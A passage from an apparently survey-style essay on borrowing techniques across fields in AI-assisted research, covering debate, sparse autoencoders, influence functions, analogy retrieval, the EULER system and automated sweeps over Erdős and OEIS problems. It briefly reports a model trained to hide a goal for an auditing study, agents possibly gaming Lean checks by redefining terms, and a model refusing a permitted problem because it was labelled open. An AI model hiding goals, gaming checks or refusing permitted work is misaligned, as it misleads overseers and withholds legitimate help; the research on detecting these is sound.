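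Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei carried the idea over in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Christiano had a background in theoretical computer science. They replaced the verifier with a human judge and the single prover with two AI debaters, each rewarded for winning. Having two debaters reduces what the judge must check. In a board game, for example, a judge verifying that a position is won would have to examine every reply to every move, but if two perfect players play it out, the judge only has to watch one game. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can settle any PSPACE question by watching an ideal debate.

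"AI safety via debate" reports a first experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a false answer, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, but real ones have limited computing time. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported from experiments with human debaters that a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that the honest debater knows must exist but cannot locate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided that the answer is not too sensitive to small errors in the intermediate estimates. Whether real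 questions meet that condition is unknown.

Experiments with language models are encouraging under favourable conditions. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied larger differences in ability. They estimated that overseers would succeed in a debate game about 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in eleven games. Their estimates for three other oversight games were below 14%.

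Seven years after debate was proposed, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute could still only sketch how a developer might use it to argue that a system is safe. Their paper, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), lists open problems, including how to show that a model good at debating is also honest. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors that occur together also applies to debate.

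### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is representing. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

Neuroscientists already had a method for recovering such directions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They described each patch of an image, x, as a sum of patterns dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimise

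- ‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term penalises an inaccurate description, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The resulting patterns resembled the edges that the cells respond to.

Researchers can apply this method to a language model by replacing the image patch with the activity of the model's neurons. Olshausen was among the first to do so, in a 2021 paper with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun. The original method solves a small optimisation problem for every input, which is slow for the billions of inputs that a language model requires. A sparse autoencoder is a simple network trained to estimate all the strengths in one pass instead. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one to break down 512 neurons of a small model into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. A year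 later, Anthropic extracted millions of features from a commercial model.

Adaptation was thus fairly quick, and the hard part has been finding out what the features are good for. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use the features to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the neurons' activity, did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on more than a hundred datasets, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

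Other work from 2025 is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. Kenny Peng and colleagues suggest that the record is mixed because sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, but less useful for detecting concepts already known. Linear probes need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect, so they can't replace sparse autoencoders in a search for the unexpected, though such a search is also much harder to score.

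### Influence functions and robust statistics

When a model behaves unexpectedly, its developers want to know which training examples caused the behavior. They could remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of millions of examples is impractical.

In work published in 1974, the statistician Frank Hampel studied a small version of this problem: how strongly a single observation affects an estimate. Suppose 100 measurements have an average of 10, and one of them is 60. Giving a measurement x a little extra weight w shifts the average by about w × (x − 10). Removing the outlier takes away a weight of 1/100, so the average should fall by about 0.5. We can estimate this without recalculating the average, and the exact fall is 0.505.

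Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the error on a test case by approximately

- (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z and g_test are gradients, which show how the error on each example responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H is a matrix that describes how the total training error curves around the trained model.

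The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is true for simple statistical models but not for neural networks. H is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided computing it in full, and Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) found an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also found that the most influential texts tended to share a theme with the model's answer in larger models, but often just shared words with it in smaller ones.

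Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence function estimates are often inaccurate for deep networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022) found that the estimates do not predict the effect of retraining from scratch well, but come close to predicting how the trained model would shift if it had to stay near its current behaviour. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports poor performance in most of the settings tested. Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that influence functions describe how data affect the range of models that random variation in training could produce, and derived them without the assumption that had failed.

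Eight years after Koh and Liang's paper, researchers were still working out what the borrowed formula measures in its new setting. They can check its results on small models by retraining them. Retraining the largest models is too expensive, so there they have to rely on whether the texts the formula picks out look plausible.

### Which step took the time

| Borrowing | Earlier work | Fit published | Slowest step afterwards |
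|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | Two medical literatures | 1986 | Testing, inconclusive in 2009 |
| Diffusion models | Jarzynski, 1997 | 2015 | Adapting, five years |
| Debate | Interactive proofs, 1985 | 2018 | Adapting and testing, both unfinished in 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, 1996 | 2021 | Testing, usefulness disputed in 2025 |
| Influence functions | Hampel, 1974 | 2017 | Adapting, theory still changing in 2025 |

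Most of the time between the dates in the second and third columns passed before anybody had the problem, so the long gaps are weaker evidence for better matching than they seem. In 1974, for example, nobody needed to explain the output of a language model. Once the problem existed, somebody who knew both fields usually saw the fit within a few years. Fish oil is the clearest exception, because the evidence was already in print but nobody had put it together.

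Faster matching alone would therefore have saved little time in most of these cases. AI agents could have considerably shortened the adaptation of diffusion models by trying hundreds of variants and keeping those with the best FID. They could not have shortened the fish oil trial in this way, because it took 17 weeks and needed patients. The alignment cases lie in between. Agents can write new debate protocols or faster approximations of H, but researchers have no agreed score for whether a debate made a model honest or whether a feature means what it seems to mean.

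### Why history gives no success rate

Five cases are too few to generalise from, and they are on record because people took an interest in the results. Jung and colleagues cite two larger studies that count papers instead. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million papers and found that those combining mostly conventional earlier work with a few rarely combined areas were nearly twice as likely to be highly cited. Vincent Larivière and colleagues (2015) analysed 9.2 million papers in 13 fields and found that those citing the least related areas together received 72% more citations than average.

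These effects are large, but they apply to published papers, not to all attempts. Suppose researchers try 1,000 unusual combinations and 1,000 ordinary ones. If 50 of the unusual attempts lead to a paper and 10% of those papers are highly cited, that gives 5 highly cited papers. If 500 of the ordinary attempts lead to a paper and 5% of those are highly cited, that gives 25. With these invented numbers, an unusual paper is twice as likely as an ordinary one to be highly cited, but an unusual attempt is only a fifth as likely as an ordinary attempt to lead to a highly cited paper.

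Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. A paper that draws on two fields can collect citations from both, whether or not its idea works better. And citing work from a distant field doesn't mean that an idea came from there. Jung and colleagues used a language model to look for real transfers among citations between papers on different topics. The model rejected about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citing paper mentioned the other work only as background.

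In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2025) avoid this last problem by collecting recombinations that researchers describe themselves. They trained a language model to find these in the abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024, and it extracted about 28,000, with an estimated accuracy of 81%. About a quarter combined ideas from different disciplines. When researchers said that one idea had inspired another, the two came from different disciplines 54% of the time, compared with 10% when they described blending two methods. This is good evidence that borrowing is common and that researchers are more likely to cross disciplines when they look for inspiration than when they combine methods.

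Published abstracts don't reveal how often borrowing works, because researchers seldom write one about a method that they carried over from another field without success. They may try it for a week, decide that it doesn't fit, and tell only their colleagues. Journal editors have little interest in such reports, and researchers have little reason to write them. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, which nobody recorded for most of the history of science.

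## Finding a technique that fits a problem and carrying it over

Experiments with software can supply some of the counts that the history of science lacks, because the experimenters fix the list of problems in advance and record the failures. Recent experiments cover the third and fourth steps of the loop, which are matching a technique to a problem and translating the technique so that it applies.

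### Why a search by topic misses techniques from other fields

Control engineers use the Kalman filter to estimate the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. Pharmacologists know the same underlying computation as Bayesian forecasting, and geoscientists know it as data assimilation. Kulikowski (2026) gives this example in *Same Problem, Different Field* to show what a search by topic misses. A pharmacologist who looks for papers on drug dosing will not find the engineers' well-tested software, because the two literatures share neither vocabulary nor citations.

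A modern retriever does more than compare words: it turns each text into a list of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. But developers usually train scientific retrievers to give a paper numbers close to those of the papers it cites. Since researchers mostly cite their own field, this training pushes papers from different fields apart.

Kulikowski had a language model describe what each paper computes without naming the field or the method. For example, it described PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages, as the long-run behaviour of a random walk on a network. The test collection had 109 papers from 18 families of methods. The score was average precision, which approaches 1 when all the right papers rank ahead of the wrong ones. Simple word matching scored 0.222 on the papers' abstracts and 0.513 on the rewritten descriptions. Four retrievers trained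 on scientific papers did worse than word matching on the abstracts.

That collection contained only methods known to occur in several fields. In a messier collection of 501 papers, three AI judges rated 8 of the 30 highest-ranked new pairs as worth trying, and none of 30 random pairs. Kulikowski then carried out four transfers. In one, a free general-purpose program reproduced the output of a specialised program for dosing antibiotics.

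A different approach is to look for terms that are starting to appear together. *AI could help human scientists pick promising research topics* (Dumé, 2026) describes a network of about 137,000 terms that a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built from 221,000 abstracts in materials science. A model predicts which pairs of terms, such as "conventional ceramic" and "graphene oxide", will become more important in the next two or three years. Researchers whom the team interviewed found some of the suggestions promising, but Pascal Friederich, who leads the team, says the system is not an "invention machine". The forecasts are based on trends and don't explain why one item in a pair would solve a problem with the other.

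### What makes two problems analogous

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that an analogy carries over the relations between things rather than their individual properties. In the analogy between an atom and the solar system, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, and it does not matter that the sun is hot.

Jung and colleagues turned this into a definition that software can apply. They describe a problem by a set of objects O and a set of relations R among them. An analogy consists of

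- a mapping M, which gives objects of one problem a counterpart in the other, and
- a set S of the relations that still hold after each object has been replaced by its counterpart.

At least two objects must have counterparts, and S must contain at least one relation. In the analogy behind diffusion models, M pairs real images with the physical system's initial state and pure noise with its final state. S contains only the relation "converts", because in both cases a gradual process converts the first object into the second.

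A single shared relation is too weak a test. Oil refineries and image generators both convert one thing into another, but nobody would study refineries to learn how to generate images. Jung and colleagues therefore also require that the two papers have no topic in common and that the older paper's contribution, carried through the mapping, help solve the new problem. The last condition matters most, and nobody can tell from the structure alone whether a pair of papers meets it.

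### How well software finds the right paper

Jung and colleagues built a test for retrievers from the real transfers of ideas they had found among citations. A language model wrote a short statement of each citing paper's problem and left out the borrowed idea. This gave 1,300 queries, 50 from each of 26 fields.

For each query, the software ranks 151 papers: the one the researchers borrowed from, and 150 that look relevant but that a language model rated as unhelpful. Recall at 10 is the share of queries for which the right paper is in the top ten. A random order would give 10/151, or about 0.07.

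| Method | Recall at 10 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.07 | 1 |
| SPECTER2, a retriever trained on citations | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Best existing retrievers | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Best retriever after fine-tuning | 0.70 | 10.6 |
| Language model as reranker | 0.81 | 12.2 |

The reranker is a language model that reads the candidates and eliminates them in rounds, as in a tournament. Its score shows that a language model can recognise the right papers. It needs far more computation per paper than a retriever, so in a large library it would have to work on a shortlist made by a retriever, and a poor retriever would leave the right paper off.

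Jung and colleagues fine-tuned existing retrievers, which means training them further on a specific task, with 10,573 more examples of borrowed ideas. One small retriever's score rose from 0.12 to 0.50, whereas the same number of examples from existing datasets raised it to 0.13 at most. When a mid-sized retriever was trained without examples from one of four broad domains, such as the health sciences, its recall in that domain still rose by at least 0.38. It had apparently learned something about how ideas transfer in general.

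The earlier budget for 500,000 pairs used a hypothetical ranking that placed a fifth of the useful pairings in the top 1%. Given these figures, a fifth was a reasonable guess. First place among 151 papers is roughly the top 1%, and the best existing retriever put the right paper first for 12% of the queries, while the reranker did so for 58%.

But the test is easier than a real search because every pool contains a useful paper, while a researcher with an unsolved problem does not know whether one exists. The right answers are also pairings that people had already published. The citing papers date from 2010 to 2025, so a language model may have been trained on some of them and may partly remember the pairings. A high score therefore shows that software can recognise a good pairing after the fact, but is weaker evidence that it can find one nobody has tried.

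Sternlicht and Hope reduced the problem of memory by training retrievers on recombinations from papers published before 2024 and testing them on later ones. Given a problem, such as generating videos that tell a coherent story, a retriever had to rank possible sources of inspiration, such as film-makers' storyboards. Training improved the median rank of the idea each paper's researchers had actually used from 1,305 to 194, and raised the share of queries with that idea in the top ten from 6% to 18%.

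That is still a low score, but only one answer counts as correct, and an open-ended problem has many reasonable ones. Sternlicht and Hope asked a few volunteers with research experience to rank suggestions for 100 problems by how helpful they were in inspiring ideas. The volunteers ranked the trained system's suggestion about as high as the real one and above a suggestion from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Nobody tested the suggestions, so the study shows that the volunteers found them stimulating, but not whether they would have worked.

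### Do well-chosen ideas beat random ones?

A language model can also propose analogies instead of retrieving papers. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) did this in two steps in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*. One call to the model listed the objects and relations in a research problem and found a problem in another field with some of the same relations. Another call used that analogy to look for a solution.

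They compared the method with simply asking for solutions and with asking for solutions from other fields. With simple requests, models named only seven or eight different fields across 150 answers to one problem. A measure of the effective number of different solutions put the 150 answers at about 6 with a plain request, 8 with a request for other fields, and 16 with analogies. Explicit analogies at least doubled the variety, but much duplication remained, which bears on the worry that copies of one model repeat each other's work.

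The proposals were also more novel. An AI judge that consulted the literature rated 50% to 69% of the analogy-based solutions as novel, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 9% of the solutions from plain requests. Human judges found the analogy-based solutions more novel than the other-fields solutions 78% of the time, and considered them a reasonable approach 67% of the time.

Shen and colleagues then had a coding agent implement one promising proposal for each of four biomedical problems. One problem was to predict how cells respond to a drug, where existing models capture the average response but miss the differences between cells. Economists face a similar problem when consumers react differently to the same policy, and they use finite mixture models, which treat a population as a blend of several groups. Combining such a model with an existing predictor reduced the error in the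 predicted range of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 on the one dataset tested, while accuracy on averages stayed similar. Another proposal used a technique from a chess program, which has tables that value a piece by its square. Adapting these tables to short strands of DNA or RNA whose effect depends on where certain patterns occur improved a simple model on most of six small datasets.

These four transfers worked, but the team chose which proposals to try, so the results do not give a success rate. The comparison also had no control group that received random analogies, so any unfamiliar idea might produce the same benefit by pushing the model away from its usual answers.

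Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, included such a group. Their system, PaperGym, holds 1,167 short summaries of methods from 446 machine-learning papers. It restates a research problem in the vocabulary of seven areas, such as robotics and speech, and retrieves summaries that match each version. The model GPT-5 then writes a proposal, and a Claude model compares proposals in pairs without knowing which condition produced them. For 30 problems, targeted ideas from several areas had this record on novelty:

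| Targeted ideas against | Wins | Losses | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved ideas | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Ideas from the problem's own area | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Ideas drawn at random | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0.86 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if both sides were equally good. None of the three p-values is below the customary 0.05, so even the advantage over no retrieval could be due to chance. With 30 comparisons, one side needs 21 wins to reach that threshold. A method that truly wins 60% of the time would reach 21 wins in only about 18% of such experiments. The result against random ideas is compatible with a true win rate from about 28% to 66%, so it does not show that targeting is useless.

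The comparison is also limited because the judge assessed how novel a proposal looked, and random ideas make almost any proposal look unusual. When the same judge considered whether proposals addressed the problem, those written without retrieval beat those given targeted ideas 15 to 6, with 9 ties. Nobody ran the proposed methods. The retrieved summaries were also a weak match, with an average relevance of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, only 1 of the 30 proposals given targeted ideas cited an idea without using it, compared with 8 of 30 given random ideas. Choosing ideas well may therefore help in building something that works, which comparing proposals for novelty would not show.

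### A translation worked in full

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that researchers worked on with Google's models. One of them, from mathematics, shows what carrying over a technique involves.

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns with as little cable as possible and can put junctions anywhere. Mathematicians call the shortest such network a Steiner tree. If three towns are at the corners of a triangle with 1 km sides, running cable along two sides uses 2 km of cable, while connecting each town to a junction in the middle uses about 1.73 km.

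The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of dots (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Each edge becomes a point in space with a 1 in the coordinates of its two vertices and 0 elsewhere. In a graph with four vertices, the edge between vertices 2 and 3 becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Two of these points are √2 apart if their edges share a vertex and 2 apart if they do not. According to the conjecture, no graph with the same number of edges has a shorter Steiner tree than the star, in which all edges meet at one vertex. Three edges give, for example:

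| Graph | Distances between the points | Length of Steiner tree |
|---|---|---|
| Star | √2, √2, √2 | 2.45 |
| Path | √2, √2, 2 | 2.73 |
| Three separate edges | 2, 2, 2 | 3.46 |

Researchers had confirmed the pattern by computer for up to ten edges but had no general proof. The model found one, which goes as follows.

1. Take any graph G and pair each of its points with a point of the star. The star's points are all √2 apart and those of G are at least √2 apart, so the pairing lengthens no distance.
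2. Take the shortest network for G. It may contain junctions, and the pairing does not cover those.
3. Apply the Kirszbraun extension theorem. If a map between points in Euclidean spaces lengthens no distance, the theorem guarantees an extension to the entire space that lengthens none either. Every junction now has a place to go.
4. Move the whole network with the extended map. It connects the star's points, and no cable has become longer. The shortest network for the star is therefore no longer than the one for G.

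The problem lacked a way to place the junctions without knowing where they are, and the theorem provides one. Karthik C. S., the computer scientist who posed the question to the model, knew theorems of this kind from other work but had not seen the connection to Steiner trees.

The match was nearly lost twice. The first model suggested the theorem, then dropped it because its proof is not elementary, though nobody had asked for an elementary proof. A second Gemini model refused to try the problem because the paper in its instructions described it as open. Karthik removed the paper, gave the model only the definitions, pointed out gaps in its argument and finally showed it the abandoned idea. The model then completed the proof. An automated loop would need to detect when an agent has discarded a good idea for a bad reason.

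A second case in Woodruff and colleagues' collection shows a different risk, that the question may already have been answered. Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi asked a model to improve a 1998 lower bound on the number of perfect matchings (ways to divide all the vertices into connected pairs) in certain graphs. The model combined ideas from statistical physics and number theory to get a slightly better bound. After publication, the mathematician Leonid Gurvits pointed out that his earlier work, which neither Kawarabayashi nor the model had found, had already answered the question.

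### What a bridge has to record

Ren (2026), in *EULER*, describes a system that makes such translations the unit of its search. EULER is a team of AI agents that works on mathematical conjectures, and it calls a translation from one field to another a bridge. Each bridge has a written record, which would look like this for the Steiner proof:

| Part of the record | In the Steiner proof |
|---|---|
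| Objects in the original problem and in the other field | Networks that join a graph's points; maps between Euclidean spaces |
| Map from the first to the second | The pairing of G's points with the star's points |
| Map back, if the argument needs one | Not needed for a comparison of lengths |
| Assumptions added | Distances are Euclidean, which the conjecture already states |
| Cases left out | None |
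| Operations that the other field makes possible | Extending the map to the junctions |
| What remains to be shown before the result counts | The moved network connects the star's points and is no longer than before |

Before they search, EULER's agents must also record the direction of implication between the original statement s and its translation t, so that they cannot reinterpret a one-way link as an equivalence once they have a result. If s implies t, a counterexample to t refutes s, but a proof of t leaves s open. For instance, every number divisible by four is even, so an odd number cannot be divisible by four, but an even number may or may not be. If t implies s, a proof of t proves s, but a counterexample to t leaves s open.

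A bridge then has to pass six tests, ordered by cost.

1. Direction: a result in the other field must support the conclusion that the problem asks for.
2. Assumptions: everything that the borrowed theorem requires must follow from the original problem or have its own proof.
3. Boundary cases: the map must work for the smallest and most extreme objects.
4. Round trip: translating there and back must preserve whatever the conclusion depends on.
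5. Tool: the other field must offer an operation that the original field lacks.
6. Return: the result must cover the whole original statement, including the exceptions.

One of EULER's successes illustrates the round-trip test. Kevin Zhao's conjecture concerns groups, which are sets with a rule for adding their elements. For one group of 128 elements, it implies that among any 12 elements, repeats allowed, some nine or fewer add up to zero. EULER represented each selection of elements as a string of 12 binary digits so that a program could check all 4,095 selections. The program's first version treated two copies of the same element as one, and the round-trip test revealed that its answers did not correspond to selections in the original problem. The corrected program found 12 elements of which at least ten are needed to add up to zero, which refutes the conjecture. Anyone can check these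 elements against the original statement without trusting the program.

EULER ranks the bridges that compete for its budget by the formula

- U = A + K + N − L − C_R − C_D.

A stands for the new operations that a bridge provides, K for how much shorter the resulting proof or certificate becomes, and N for the absence of the same tool in nearby fields. L is the information lost in translation, C_R the effort of carrying the result back, and C_D the effort of running the least demanding test that could reject the bridge. Agents score each term from 0 to 4 and divide by 4, so U lies between −3 and 3. An unknown gain counts as 0 and an unknown loss as 1, so a vague analogy starts near the bottom of the range. A bridge with A = 1, K = 0.75, N = 1 and 0.25 for each of L, C_R and C_D scores 2.

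### EULER's results on 120 conjectures

Ren tested EULER on 120 recent conjectures from papers by researchers active in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures. EULER resolved 13 of them, proving 10 and refuting 3. It obtained results under extra assumptions for 27 more and proved special cases of another 18. It left 59 unresolved, and reviewers rejected its conclusions on the remaining 3.

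| Bridges available | Resolved | Incorrect conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct search) | 8 | 4 |
| To neighbouring fields | 9 | 3 |
| To distant fields, chosen at random | 8 | 4 |
| To distant fields, chosen by retrieval | 8 | 3 |
| All kinds, without the six tests | 12 | 9 |
| Full system | 13 | 3 |

With the six tests, 3 of 16 claimed solutions were wrong, compared with 9 of 21 without them, while the number of resolutions stayed about the same. This matters a great deal in a loop where experts' time is scarce. The evidence is suggestive (p = 0.07). Testing early also worked better than testing after the search, which led to 11 resolutions and 7 errors at a higher cost.

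The full system's overall gain is uncertain. It resolved six conjectures that retrieval from distant fields alone did not, and missed one that such retrieval resolved, a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is −0.1 to 8.4 points and the p-value is 0.125, so the true gain could be zero. Each resolution also cost about 12% more than with direct search, with an interval from 9% less to 36% more.

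Distance between fields did not predict success. Ren had annotators score distance before the search, for example by whether a bridge changed the type of object or the community of experts. Bridges to distant fields did no better than direct search, and those to neighbouring fields resolved one more conjecture. When bridges to neighbouring fields failed, it was most often because they added no new operation, while those to distant fields most often failed on direction or on an assumption that the original problem did not meet.

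As in PaperGym, retrieving distant ideas did no better than drawing them at random. But a further experiment suggests that the choice can matter if the criterion is right. Given the same pool of bridges, EULER resolved the following numbers of conjectures on average:

| Rule for choosing bridges | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between the texts | 7.4 |
| Random choice | 8.6 |
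| The formula for U | 12.8 |
| Best bridge, chosen with hindsight | 17.2 |

Matching by similarity did worse than chance, perhaps because similar texts come from fields with similar tools. The formula favors tools that the original field lacks. In another comparison, a description of the other field without its tools raised the average from 7.2 to 8.0, the tools without the description raised it to 7.8, and the two together raised it to 12.8. The agents needed both a program or theorem they could apply and an account of how it applied to the problem.

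EULER left 107 conjectures unresolved. For 72 of them, the pool contained no useful bridge, so better ranking would not have helped. In 15 cases a useful bridge was ranked too low, in 7 a test held one back, and in 13 the search ran out of budget. On this set of problems, then, EULER was limited more by which techniques were in the pool than by how it chose among them.

### Conditions that disappear in translation

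The test for assumptions addresses an error that language models make systematically. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rewrite mathematical statements in the language of a neighbouring field. For example, a vector space is a special case of a more general structure called a module, one whose scaling factors form a field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. Every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks from which one can assemble each element in exactly one way, but many modules don't. Replacing "vector space" with "module" in that theorem without adding the condition about division therefore makes it false.

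When the models translated into the more general language, 60.6% of their rewrites covered more cases than the original and none covered fewer. When they translated the other way, 28.3% covered fewer cases and 0.3% covered more. Carelessness alone would have produced errors in both directions. Only 21.6% of the rewrites stated the condition implied by the original wording. All seven models showed this pattern, though the most capable one widened statements the least.

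Some of the widened statements are still true but make a different claim from the original, so checking whether they are correct does not reveal the error. Instructing the models to state every necessary condition raised the share of statements that did so to 89.2%, but the models then also kept conditions that had become redundant. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not solve the problem. Separately comparing what each version assumes, as in EULER, is a more promising safeguard.

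People make this mistake too. When researchers applied influence functions to neural networks, they kept the formula even though its assumption of a single best solution no longer held.

### The same tests on an alignment technique

Ren warns that the results may not extend beyond combinatorics, because many other areas of mathematics lack tests that can easily reject a bad bridge. Alignment research has a similar difficulty, but some of the six tests need only a careful reading of the borrowed theorem. Debate, which adapts interactive proofs to supervising AI systems, is a useful trial case.

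Debate clearly passes the tool test, because ordinary human feedback has no equivalent of the protocol that debate borrows. The assumption test reveals a familiar gap, since the theorem assumes perfect debaters and real ones are imperfect. An agent could have flagged this gap in 2018 from the statement of the theorem alone, but experiments were needed to find out how much it mattered.

The return test is harder to pass. The theorem concerns the judge's verdict at the end of a debate, while a developer wants to know whether the model is honest outside debates. Anyone could substitute the twelve elements into the original statement of Zhao's conjecture and see that it fails, but a claim about how a model will behave in use can't be checked this way. By EULER's standards, debate would count as a conditional result, which is a valid argument listed with its unproved assumptions. Of the 120 conjectures,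 27 had results of this kind.

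## What large sweeps over open problems have yielded

Some of the sweeps that AI companies and research groups have run since late 2025 are larger than Ren's list of 120 conjectures, covering up to 700 problems. The organisers also report their failures, so we can calculate each sweep's yield and, in some cases, the cost per resolved problem.

### 700 Erdős problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia uses a Gemini model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and check them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers remained after each stage.

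| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |

The other 50 technically correct answers solved unintended, often trivial versions of the problems. Usually Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In some cases the site, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem and made it too easy.

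Nine of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions. Searching for these took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs.

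The yield was therefore 1.9% for useful answers and 0.6% for new ones. The mathematicians graded 50 answers for every new solution. Aletheia may have produced a few more, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that failed its own check.

Finding old solutions is also useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) mentions that mathematicians have wasted effort on Erdős problems with known answers. In early 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature searches. That is about 25 a month. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems were changed to "solved", or between five and six a month. AI does not account for the entire difference, because the Erdős problems site also attracted many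 more people during this period.

### What a Lean proof settles

The other sweeps of open problems described here used Lean, a programming language for mathematics, to check proofs. An AI system writes its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accepted proof shows only that the exact statement written in Lean follows from the given axioms and definitions. People still have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new.

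An agent could try to cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator compiles the agent's file in isolation, compares the statement with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

Misstated problems are harder to detect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, in which contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. Some were mistranslated into Lean. In other cases, the original omitted a condition that specialists take for granted or was itself wrong. When the library's maintainers audited 100 statements outside the open category, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four of the 14 could not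 be proved as written. Three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one of those three might count as a success without answering the real question.

Lean therefore shifts much of the experts' work from checking proofs to checking statements. This saves a lot of time in a large sweep, because an expert only has to review each statement once, however many proofs agents submit.

### DeepMind's agent: 9 of 353 and 44 of 492

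*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports two sweeps with an agent called AlphaProof Nexus. According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), the agent keeps a collection of unfinished Lean proofs. Copies of a Gemini model revise these drafts and can call on AlphaProof, a specialised proof-search program, to fill individual gaps. Other copies rank the drafts to decide which to develop further.

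The first sweep covered the 353 Erdős statements then formalized in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

Those nine statements belong to only seven problems, because the library divides some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth, number 741, is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question is still open for a third. The other two problems remain open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

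The second sweep used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database where contributors also record conjectures about the sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures and asked a Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. They dropped eight for technical reasons, and the agent resolved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. Human reviewers found no misstatements among the 44.

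### General-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures

Adamczewski gave the OEIS conjectures to ordinary language models with simple tools, including a command line, a text editor and Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. A second checking program lowered Claude's count to 144, mainly because five conjectures had defective Lean statements.

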